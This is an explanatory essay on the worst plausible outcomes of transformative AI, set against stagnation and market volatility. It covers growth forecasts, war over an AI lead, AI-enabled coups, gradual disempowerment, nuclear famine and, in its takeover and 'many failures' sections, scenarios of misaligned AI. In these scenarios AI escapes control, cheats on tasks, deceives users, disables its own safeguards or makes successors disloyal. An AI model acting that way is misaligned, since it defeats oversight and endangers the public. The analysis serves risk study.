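# The worst plausible outcomes of transformative AI: catastrophic regression compared with stagnation and market volatility

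## The outcomes being compared and how they are measured

Transformative AI is AI that can do most economically valuable work and affects society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Economists, forecasters and AI researchers disagree about what its bad outcomes would look like. Some picture a regression of civilisation, with war, famine and the loss of working institutions, while others picture slow growth and unstable markets.

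In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists, experienced forecasters and members of the public to predict the course of the US economy and explain their reasons. Explaining a forecast of economic growth, one economist wrote that AI might advance faster than our ability to control it, and that large-scale conflict or the misuse of bioweapons could then destroy most of civilisation. An AI policy expert, also forecasting growth, focused on the stock market and wrote that if AI falls short of expectations, firms will find it much harder to raise more capital.

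Whether these two people disagree at all depends on what the terms mean, and on which question each of them was answering.

### What counts as transformative

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings on a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, interpret him as also meaning that the change would happen far faster than those revolutions did. People tend to underestimate how high this standard is. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that adopted the definition, found that most newcomers misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" sounds so similar. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of AI surveillance, which might irreversibly change the power of authoritarian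 governments to suppress dissent but would still fall far short of Karnofsky's standard.

Other writers define the term by what the machines can do. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) requires that unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans. The investor Vinod Khosla proposes a lower threshold of 80 per cent of the tasks in 80 per cent of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues object to counting tasks because the tasks people do for a living keep changing, and machines have probably already taken over more than 80 per cent of what people did in 1800. For a 2025 conference, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek avoided this problem by telling contributors to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center" (*Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*). The phrase, from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, means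 millions of systems at the level of the brightest human minds, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

Some stricter definitions use economic statistics. One common threshold is output growth of 30 per cent a year, about ten times the average since industrialisation. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) preferred total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), their definition requires AI to raise TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical rate.

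Defining transformative AI by fast growth rules out stagnation before anyone looks at the evidence, while defining it by what it can do leaves stagnation possible.

### Regression, stagnation and volatility

Catastrophic regression is a large and lasting fall in living conditions, population or social order, through war, famine or the loss of institutions. Institutions are lost when the courts, governments, markets and services a society depends on fail or are captured. World war, revolution and civil war cut Russian output per head by more than half between 1913 and 1921. Famine then killed around five million people in 1921 and 1922.

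Forecasters often use sharper thresholds that are easily confused with regression. In the surveys used in later sections, a global catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Ruined courts and a halving of world income could amount to a terrible regression without meeting either threshold.

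Stagnation means years or decades of growth at or below the recent trend, without a collapse. In Japan, for example, share and land prices fell steeply after 1990, and growth dropped from about 4 per cent a year in the 1980s to roughly 1 per cent over the next two decades. Courts, ministries and hospitals kept working, and Japan remained one of the world's richest countries.

Market volatility means large swings in asset prices and credit, including crashes that reduce output and employment. The Nasdaq index, made up largely of technology shares, lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, yet the US recession of 2001 was mild. The crash of 2008 spread to the banks and sharply reduced lending, and US unemployment rose to 10 per cent.

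As Japan shows, these categories overlap. Its long stagnation began with a crash.

### Growth, productivity and forecasts

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services a country produces in a given period. Real GDP leaves out the effect of rising prices. Economists usually quote its growth as a yearly rate, and over five years the rate is

$$g = \left(\frac{Y_5}{Y_0}\right)^{1/5} - 1$$

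where $Y_0$ is real GDP at the start and $Y_5$ real GDP at the end. US growth over the five years to 2025 averaged 2.4 per cent. According to Karger and colleagues, government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 per cent over the medium run and 1.7 per cent over the long run.

Small differences in annual growth compound into large differences in the size of the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the survey for general readers, compares growth of 2.5 and 3.5 per cent a year. By 2050 the economy reaches $43.7 trillion at the slower rate and $54.7 trillion, or 25 per cent more, at the faster one.

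If the recent trend is 2.4 per cent, growth of 1.7 or 2.0 per cent already meets the definition of stagnation, so the mild end of stagnation is what most official forecasters expect. People would still grow richer, but they would miss the further gains AI might have brought, which is a different kind of loss from a famine.

Growth rates are a clumsy measure of catastrophe. An economy that halves in five years has shrunk by about 13 per cent a year, but once it starts to rebuild from the ruins its growth rate may look excellent. The survey's long-range question covered only the years from 2045 to 2050, so a collapse in 2035 with a brisk recovery could have registered as a boom. The economist who imagined the destruction of most of civilisation wrote that growth would fall to zero. Taken literally, zero growth describes an economy that has stayed the same size. (The survey's instructions were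 to enter minus 100 per cent if human economic activity ceased.)

Agrawal and colleagues cite work by Coyle and Poquiz on how GDP statistics miss free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. Some measured stagnation might therefore hide real gains.

TFP separates working better from working with more. *AI and the Economy* (2026) gives the standard relation:

$$Y = TFP \cdot f(L, K, \ldots)$$

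Output depends on labour, capital and the efficiency with which firms combine them, known as total factor productivity (TFP). Nobody observes TFP directly. Economists estimate how much growth came from extra labour and capital and attribute the rest to TFP, so RAND, the policy research institute, describes it as a residual. Suppose GDP grows by 2.4 per cent, labour by 0.5 per cent and capital by 3 per cent, with labour earning 65 per cent of national income and capital 35 per cent. Labour then accounts for about 0.3 percentage points of the growth and capital for about 1.05, leaving TFP growth of 1 per cent or so. That is close to the actual recent US figure. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the average after the Second World War at around 2 per cent. A three-to-five-fold increase in TFP growth from today's rate would mean 3 to 5 per cent a year, well above that post-war average.

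The distinction matters for AI because data centres are capital. A country can build many of them and record higher GDP with hardly any change in TFP. Labour productivity, or GDP per hour of work, reflects both added capital and changes in TFP. *Understanding AI and productivity*, an article from EIG, a Washington research group, calculates that a lasting rise in US productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 per cent a year would leave GDP per head 7 per cent higher after a decade. That gain would be substantial, but not comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

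Forecasts of these quantities usually come as percentiles. The forecaster thinks the outcome has a one-in-ten chance of falling below the 10th percentile, an even chance of falling below the 50th, or median, and a one-in-ten chance of exceeding the 90th. The range from the 10th to the 90th is an 80 per cent interval. For growth up to 2030, assuming very rapid AI progress, the economists in the survey gave a typical median of 3.3 per cent and an interval from 1.2 to 5.5 per cent.

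A 10th-percentile growth forecast can leave out catastrophes that the forecaster considers less than 10 per cent likely. Someone who sees a 9 per cent chance of human extinction can still enter 1 per cent growth as their 10th percentile, but at a 10 per cent chance the entry would drop to minus 100 per cent. One economist in the survey entered minus 100 per cent for 2050, citing at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, while expecting growth of 3.5 per cent a year up to 2030.

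A conditional forecast is one that a person makes on the assumption that a stated scenario comes true. An unconditional forecast takes in all the scenarios, each with its own probability. For average growth the link is

$$E[g] = p \, E[g \mid \text{rapid}] + (1-p) \, E[g \mid \text{not rapid}]$$

where $p$ is the probability of rapid AI progress. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A expects growth of 8 per cent if AI advances rapidly and 2 per cent otherwise, and gives rapid progress a 40 per cent chance. Forecaster B expects 6 per cent and 2.4 per cent, and gives it 10 per cent. Their overall averages come to 4.4 and about 2.8 per cent. If B came round to A's odds on rapid progress and changed nothing else, B's average would rise to 3.8 and about two-thirds of the gap would close. So a quarrel that sounds like economics may be mostly about how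 fast AI will improve. It may also be the reverse, and only conditional forecasts can settle which.

### Three questions that people run together

"How badly could this go?" can mean at least three things.

"Worst plausible outcome" can mean the worst outcome imaginable. For transformative AI, that is extinction or something on that scale, and only proof that such an outcome is impossible would change this.

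The "worst plausible outcome" can mean the most severe outcome that is still plausible, which requires a probability threshold. If the threshold is 5 per cent, for example, we add up the probabilities of the outcomes, starting with the most severe, and stop when the total reaches 5 per cent. There is no agreed threshold. Engineers who build dams and nuclear plants worry about risks far smaller than one in a hundred, whereas a company drawing up a five-year plan may ignore anything below one in ten.

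And it can mean the bad outcome that is most likely, however mild.

Suppose a person gives extinction a 1 per cent chance, a regression short of extinction 4 per cent, a severe market crash 15 per cent, stagnation 30 per cent, and a good outcome the remaining 50. Suppose also that this person considers a severe crash worse than stagnation. The worst outcome imaginable is extinction. The worst plausible outcome is regression if the bar for plausibility is a 5 per cent chance of something at least that bad, and a market crash if the bar is 10 per cent. The most likely bad outcome is stagnation. People who share all these beliefs could still disagree because they are answering different questions.

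A similar difference separates the two survey respondents. The economist was describing how bad things could get in the rapid-progress scenario, but thought major global shocks before 2030 too improbable to include in the forecast, and expected growth of 4 per cent a year, well above the survey's typical 2.5. The policy expert was explaining an unconditional forecast and, with the current stock market in mind, described what might go wrong on the present course. Each could accept the other's reasoning without changing their own forecast.

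That does not settle every dispute, because people also disagree about the probabilities and about whether a small chance of an enormous loss should outweigh a large chance of a modest one.

### How stagnation can follow from transformative AI

There are three ways to make sense of a technology that is on the scale of the Industrial Revolution yet leaves growth no better than before.

If the expected transformation does not arrive, there is no transformative AI under any definition, and the stagnation is an outcome of having bet on it. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) warns that the bet could also cause debt crises and inflation in countries whose governments borrow against AI revenues that never come.

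Capable AI may exist but spread slowly. Karger and colleagues told their respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people used it, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integration could hold back its use. AI held back in this way would be transformative by the ability-based definitions but not yet by Karnofsky's.

The gains from AI may also be real but offset by other losses. If AI adds two percentage points to growth while an ageing population and trade wars subtract two, the statistics show nothing unusual. It is hard to call this a bad outcome of AI, since growth would have been lower without it. The description fits better when AI causes the losses. One superforecaster in the survey (someone with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) expected that mass layoffs and the damage from data centres' energy and water use would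 eventually outweigh the gains from AI.

When asked to assume that AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists in the survey still typically gave a one-in-ten chance that US growth in the late 2040s would be below 1 per cent a year. Their written reasons show that some of that probability reflects catastrophe, but a single percentile cannot show how much.

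## How AI could lead to war and the loss of institutions

Countries went to war and lost their courts and parliaments long before AI, but AI could give them a new reason to fight and let rulers do without the people they now depend on. Since 2025, researchers have described four main routes to disaster: a war between great powers over advanced AI, the capture of a state by a small group, a slow drift in which institutions stop serving people, and an accumulation of smaller failures. A takeover by AI systems with their own goals would have much the same result. All of these depend on steps that may never happen, and much of the disagreement is about those steps.

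### War over a decisive lead

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Schmidt once ran Google; and Wang now runs AI at Meta. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja restated the argument and responded to its critics.

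If a country hands AI research over to AI systems that design their own successors, a lead of a few months could grow into sole possession of superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly every kind of thinking. It might design missile defences, drones and cyberweapons good enough to neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent. An American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia. Even allies would worry that the leading country might lose control of its superintelligence.

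A country might pre-emptively sabotage a rival's AI development. It might start by corrupting a training run, then attack data centres through their computer networks or cut off the supply of chips, and fire missiles if those measures failed. Lax security at most AI labs makes sabotage easier, and large data centres give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground. If the country under attack retaliated, the conflict could become a war between two nuclear powers.

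Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage could prevent this war. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which a country that launches nuclear weapons expects nuclear retaliation. Under MAIM, governments would carry out the sabotage before the harm occurred, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They would say in advance what they would not tolerate, respond in small steps, and eventually let each other inspect their data centres.

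A simple sum shows when an attack would look worthwhile. Let $q$ be the chance, in a government's own estimation, that its rival is about to gain a decisive lead, $D$ the loss if that happens, $s$ the chance that an attack prevents it, and $C$ the cost of the attack, including retaliation. Attacking looks better than waiting when

$$q \, s \, D > C$$

In an invented example where $D$ is 100, a covert cyberattack has a 30 per cent chance of working and would do the attacking government 2 units of harm. The attack looks worthwhile once the government's suspicion passes about 7 per cent. If a missile attack works half the time but would do the government 50 units of harm, because the rival has nuclear weapons, it never looks worthwhile, even if the government is certain about the threat. The danger is that a government chooses sabotage because it expects little harm, and the sabotage leads to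 a far more harmful war.

This also means better security at AI labs could make things worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with ballistic missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja partly agree, and advise against protecting AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

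Most critics of MAIM focus on $q$. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that the United States and China can see each other's progress well enough. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it was racing ahead. They might also miss a new algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed far less money and computing power than its American competitors, and senior US officials said they were surprised. Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, and so has reason to attack even earlier.

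*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that nobody has defined limits on AI development that are clear enough to monitor. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments could tell who had sabotaged a project or be sure of retaliating.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can deter without anyone knowing who did it, because the project fails either way. They also argue that limits can be vague and still deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying where the line is, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. They say there would be time to react, because most projections have the last stretch to superintelligence taking months or years. Their broadest reply is that a race to superintelligence carries the dangers of false alarms and sudden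 breakthroughs with or without MAIM. That is a reasonable defence of MAIM, but in making it they concede that these dangers could lead to war.

$D$ is probably the weakest link. The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that a lead in AI would not cancel a nuclear deterrent. A first strike would have to destroy every enemy weapon on the first attempt, and nobody can rehearse it. The defender can use decoys, choose its moves at random, or disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If missile defences became perfect, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite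 safe from invasion. Fearon also draws on Edward Geist, who argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that no computer could combine sensor readings well enough to guarantee the success of such a strike, because too much of the necessary information is missing.

Fearon admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people in the chain of command. He also thinks nuclear powers can still stumble into war when both care intensely about something, such as Taiwan, because each then tries to win by taking greater risks than the other.

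Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, warns that fear of an AI-enabled first strike could lead to an attack even if such a strike is not technically feasible. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They thought a country more likely to attack to keep its monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, than to stop a rival from gaining one. This reverses the usual account, in which the country that is behind attacks the one that is ahead.

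The newsletter Import AI, discussing a later version of their study, raised the concern that if belief in powerful AI makes leaders more willing to attack, explaining the technology to them may itself be dangerous. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a similar pattern in exercises about a sudden AGI breakthrough. Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the US government's normal procedures.

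Military use of AI could also raise the risk of nuclear war. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement does not cover the software used to inform that decision. If a president has ten minutes to decide and is given a confident AI-written assessment, human control may be only a formality.

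There is little agreement on how to respond to these risks. Sarah Kreps thinks the long, uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is the problem because competitors in a hurry neglect safety. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should prepare to withstand the shocks, whoever develops AGI first.

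### Seizing a state without soldiers or clerks

In August 1991, Communist hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, other troops wavered, and the coup collapsed within three days. Every would-be dictator needs people to drive the tanks, make the arrests and process the paperwork, and any of them may refuse.

AI could remove the problem. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explained how in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). As Fearon summarises their work, a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI company could build an AI workforce secretly loyal to one person, and perhaps give it control of robots and drones.

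The early steps may look harmless. A government might automate its tax office to save money, then its police analysis and part of its army. Each change removes some people who might have objected to an unlawful order, and the software that replaces them carries out the order when it comes.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, imagines a US government that uses AI to pursue its political opponents through the tax system in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He calls this a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter". AI systems would not leak the plan to a newspaper or resign, as human tax officials might. The usual checks might also come too late, since Congress and the courts have been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI, and surveillance laws did not anticipate what it can do.

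The weakest link in this causal chain is the step from bureaucratic persecution to physical force. Harassing opponents with audits requires only access to records and software that follows orders, but holding a capital against a hostile crowd requires soldiers or a great many reliable machines. Fearon points out that new weapons in general, however brilliant their design, still need factories, production lines and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another. A leader who wants a drone army needs the cooperation of all those people before it can replace them. For at least some years, slow persecution through the bureaucracy looks more feasible than a coup carried out by machines.

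The AI systems might also refuse to help with a power grab. Anthropic, for example, has written guidance for its Claude models on avoiding harmful concentrations of power. Barak supports the aim but expects the method to fail. A model inside a classified military network has very little information about the outside world, and that may not be enough to identify its task as part of a power grab. Armed forces will also want systems that follow predictable rules, which creates pressure to remove the refusals. Barak also does not want an AI to leak secrets on its own judgement, even for a good cause.

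Barak would rather use AI for oversight. Investigators can erase an AI monitor's memory after an inspection, so they can show it more secret material than they could show a human inspector. Nobody can hide wrongdoing from it in a large volume of documents, either. This works only if courts, legislators and the press have strong AI of their own, because a monitor that reports to the leader under investigation offers no protection.

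Capture may also bring poverty or violence, depending on who takes control and how people respond, so its outcomes vary widely in severity.

### Institutions that no longer need people

A captured state has a captor. In the scenario that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe, nobody has to seize anything.

One argument is that governments have served people because they needed taxpayers and soldiers, and companies have because they needed workers. Both therefore had reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. The US federal government, for example, gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes. If AI did most of the work, governments would tax AI profits instead, and citizens would lose much of their leverage.

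The decline then happens through ordinary business decisions. A company replaces staff with AI because AI is cheaper, and its competitors do the same or go out of business. The companies that profit use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation, and governments come to depend on them for revenue. AI also gives the state new influence over culture and behaviour, which makes it harder for citizens to organise. People might try to protect their jobs through politics, but the same economic pressure has already weakened their political influence. In the end, they still have courts, parliaments and markets but have little influence over what these institutions do.

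Oil states offer a rough test. Several Gulf monarchies rely largely on oil revenue and give their citizens little say in government, which fits the theory. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy. That is encouraging but not decisive, because Norway already had strong institutions and still needed its workers.

In October 2026 the idea of gradual disempowerment reached a much larger audience when CBS News published Raviv (2026), *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. Landymore (2026) reports in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* that Jay Chooi, whose company evaluates robots in the workplace, told CBS that gradual disempowerment was at the very top of his list. He said many people feel powerless because solving it would take a society-wide effort. Landymore also describes signs of growing dependence on AI, such as students who let it do their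 thinking and hikers who followed its directions and got stranded on a dangerous mountain. These examples show individuals handing over their judgement, but they are weak evidence for the larger claim about whether governments and companies still have reason to serve people.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the paper's authors, argued in an interview recorded in August 2025 that competition could push people out of power even if every AI system faithfully did what its operators wanted. A company with perfectly obedient AI would still have the same reason to lay off its staff. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* includes the objection that corrigible AI, meaning AI that accepts correction, would be relevant to exactly this sort of problem. But corrigible AI still requires people who are willing and able to correct it.

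The theory's weakest point is its assumption that people will put up little resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. Historically, people have resisted technologies that threatened their livelihoods. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did so in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The workers now at risk include many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička also sees no reason to expect one smooth decline across the whole world, because countries differ. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate.

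Kulveit and colleagues consider the possibility of revolt, but Jedlička reads them as giving it little space and assuming that AI-equipped security forces would contain it. The machine-breakers are an awkward precedent for both sides, because they rebelled but did not stop the machines from being adopted.

Jedlička suggests instead that people's expectations of AI could cause upheaval, much as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. He calls this upheaval a "social singularity" and thinks it could arrive before the technology that people fear. People who depended on AI for their income would defend it, while those who had lost work or freedom would oppose it. Their conflict might lead to sensible regulation or to violence. If he is right, a gradual loss of human power is less likely, but political conflict is more likely and can destroy institutions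 faster. He also accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society more slowly than these scenarios assume. They distinguish inventing a method from building useful products and from adoption, which can take decades because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about that long to make good use of electric motors. Adoption is slower still in fields where mistakes can cause serious harm, such as medicine. Slow adoption would give institutions time to respond with familiar tools such as audits, liability and regulation, while more and more human work would consist of supervising AI.

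Slow adoption would weaken any scenario that depends on surprise. It would weaken gradual disempowerment less, because that was already expected to be slow. Companies would still have a reason to cut human supervisors once the supervisors became the slowest part of the process. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor predict would give people more time, but whether that is enough depends on whether voters use their political leverage before they lose it.

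### Takeover by misaligned AI

In the routes described so far, AI broadly does what somebody wants. A misaligned AI has different goals from the people who built it, and if it is capable enough, it might take control for itself.

Barak compares two well-known stories about how this could happen. In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable escapes and releases a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and laboratories. In the scenario *AI 2027*, each generation of AI helps to build the next, until one generation secretly makes its successor even less loyal to humans. Barak finds *AI 2027* much more realistic because it doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability, though he thinks it has become less likely.

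His reason is that current models misbehave in a limited way. A model may cheat on its task or take a forbidden shortcut, but models generally do not pretend to work while pursuing an unrelated plan. If that holds, developers can use one AI to monitor another without much fear that the two will collude. The takeover scenarios depend on an AI having a hidden, lasting goal that survives training and monitoring, and that is their most doubtful step.

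It may not stay doubtful. Barak suggests thinking of misalignment as a quantity that changes continuously as AI helps to build better AI. In the simplest version,

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = k\,m$$

where $m$ is the amount of misalignment. If $k$ is positive, small faults grow from one generation to the next, and if it is negative, they shrink. Barak thinks it very unlikely that $k$ will be exactly zero. He is optimistic that developers can make it negative, but says that this remains to be seen.

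### Many failures at once

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, used to picture AI going wrong in one main way, but in *Catastrophe through Chaos* (Hobbhahn, 2025) he no longer singles out one cause. If AI ends in catastrophe, he expects it to look more like the summer of 1914, when governments under pressure made decisions that each seemed defensible but led to a world war.

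His scenario takes place between the arrival of transformative AI and that of superintelligence, a period he puts at six months to three years. Developers can control their systems well enough to make them enormously useful, but do not know how to control anything much smarter. AI agents regularly deceive their users and try to switch off their own safeguards. Companies catch most of these attempts and keep using the agents because they are so good at their jobs. At least three companies are within six months of one another, so none dares to pause. The US military and the AI companies share control of the technology but have not settled who is responsible for what.

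Several dangers then become serious at the same time. A country might start a war to prevent a rival's AI lead or exploit its own, or a malicious group might release a new disease. A company or government might become too powerful for anyone to restrain, or an AI might escape control. Hobbhahn does not claim to know which would come first.

Barak calls his version a "hot mess". In his example, people blame AI for heavy job losses, and public anger slows the building of data centres. Computing power runs short, so companies reserve it for their most profitable customers, which increases resentment. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that does significant damage, though far short of a catastrophe. The US government panics and bans the general release of new models. Only the labs and the national security agencies now have access to the best AI, and the public hears only rumours about it. China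 stops publishing its models and begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and attacks the other.

Barak's story ends in the war that Hendrycks and his co-authors fear, but the steps leading to it are unemployment, a shortage of computing power and an overreaction to terrorism, none of which is a catastrophe in itself.

Studying each danger separately can miss most of the risk, because one danger can make others more likely. In an invented example, five dangers each have a 3 per cent chance of striking in a given year, and institutions can cope with any one of them alone. If the dangers are independent, the chance of two or more in the same year is under 1 per cent. Now suppose that once one has struck, each of the others has a 20 per cent chance of following in the same year, because the government is distracted and trust has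 fallen. The chance of two or more rises to over 8 per cent.

Jedlička discusses a related mechanism proposed by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In it, manipulation, security breaches, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights slowly weaken a society's ability to recover, until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived.

These scenarios are hard to test. Barak's example has about ten steps. Even if the job losses at the start happened, and each later step had an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have only about an 11 per cent chance of happening. Barak could fairly answer that his example is one of many possible illustrations. But if any sequence of troubles can end in disaster, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. Hobbhahn calls his own scenario unsatisfying because it gives so little idea of what to prepare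 for.

The least convincing step in this scenario is the failure to recover between one shock and the next. Governments have pulled back before under the kind of pressure Hobbhahn describes. In October 1962, the American and Soviet leaders were short of time, badly informed and surrounded by advisers who wanted to attack, but they still ended the Cuban missile crisis without going to war. An early AI accident might likewise frighten governments into adopting useful rules, which is the kind of corrective feedback that Jedlička finds missing from gradual scenarios. Barak worries that the correction could go too far, with a public backlash keeping AI out of hospitals and cars, where it would do a lot of good, while armies rush to put it into autonomous weapons.

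Frequent AI failures could also continue without causing a collapse. RAND (2026) suggested in July that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life, so that the value of AI will depend on what remains after subtracting the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country in that position would have working courts and no famine, but it might spend much of its gain from AI on repairing the damage.

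## Famine, depth of collapse and recovery

Modern farms depend on diesel, fertiliser and pesticides from distant factories, and more than half of the world's people live in towns and cities that grow little of their own food. A war or a long power cut can therefore cause famine in a country even if its fields are undamaged. Researchers have studied such famines in some detail, but almost none of their work concerns AI. Their studies assume a nuclear war or a power grid failure, whatever its cause, so anyone who applies the results to AI has to show separately that AI would cause such an event.

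### How a breakdown becomes a famine

Tractors and lorries soon run out of fuel, because refineries and filling-station pumps need electricity. Fertiliser factories also stop, but farmers can use the fertiliser already in their barns and soil, so the first harvest may be tolerable and the second far worse.

Crops that do grow still have to reach the cities, and people there have to be able to pay for them. If banks cannot process payments, shopkeepers cannot restock and farmers cannot buy seed. Governments that fear a shortage also tend to restrict food exports, as India and Vietnam did with rice in 2007 and 2008. These restrictions shift the shortage to countries that rely on imports.

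People can starve even when the harvest is close to normal. Between two and three million people died in the 1943 famine in Bengal, then under British rule. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that the rice supply that year was only about 5 per cent below its recent average, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had raised the price of rice much faster than the wages of farm labourers. Officials had confiscated boats to keep them from the Japanese, and neighbouring provinces blocked the grain trade. Some historians think crop disease did more damage than Sen's figures show, but most of those who died were still people who could no longer afford rice. If millions of people lost their wages to AI and no government replaced that income, they could starve even when food was plentiful.

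### Losing the sun

Nuclear war adds a cause of famine that no government could remove. Sunlight heats the soot from burning cities and lifts it into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. The soot then spreads around the world and reduces the sunlight reaching the ground for years.

The best-known estimate of the consequences is a 2022 study in Nature Food led by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, which Scientific American covered in *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*. Xia's team ran a climate model with six amounts of soot, used the resulting weather to model four main crops and ocean fisheries, and estimated how much food each country would have in the second year. The five smaller amounts come from wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest from a war between Russia and the United States with its allies.

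| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Direct deaths (millions) | Change in world food calories, year 2 | People without food by the end of year 2 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 | +14% | 255 |
| 16 | 250 | 52 | −6% | 926 |
| 27 | 250 | 97 | −17% | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 | 127 | −28% | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 | 164 | −37% | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 | −77% | 5,341 |

These figures assume that people eat half the grain that would normally go to livestock. Farmland cools by up to 1.5°C in the mildest case and nearly 15°C in the most severe. In the most severe case, crops yield about 90 per cent fewer calories three to four years after the war. Northern countries suffer most, while Australia does comparatively well because its wheat still grows.

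The number of people a country can feed is

$$N = \min\left(P, \frac{F}{1911}\right)$$

where $P$ is its population, $F$ the calories available each day, and 1,911 the daily calories a person needs. Everyone else gets nothing and dies. Suppose a country of 50 million people has 60 billion calories a day. It can feed about 31 million of them, and the other 19 million starve. An equal share would be 1,200 calories each, and everybody would waste away. The brutal rationing in the formula keeps as many people alive as possible, so it makes the death toll lower than it might really be.

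Xia's team also assumed that all international trade in food would stop, which raises the toll. In the mildest case, the world has more food for people than before the war because people eat animal feed, yet 255 million starve because the food is in the wrong countries. By the team's figures, stopping trade in 2010 with no war, and with livestock fed as usual, would have left about 5 per cent of the population unfed, or roughly 350 million people. In the 47-million-tonne case, two and a half billion people could starve, but there would be enough food for everyone if the world shared it equally, households wasted none and people ate all the feed grain.

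A complete halt to trade is pessimistic but not absurd. In models of the food trade with 37 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, most countries lose between half and all of their food imports, mainly because harvests fail in the big exporting countries.

The mildest war would kill about 4 per cent of the world's population, too few to count as a global catastrophe under the definition used in the forecasting surveys. The next mildest would kill about 15 per cent, which is enough to count.

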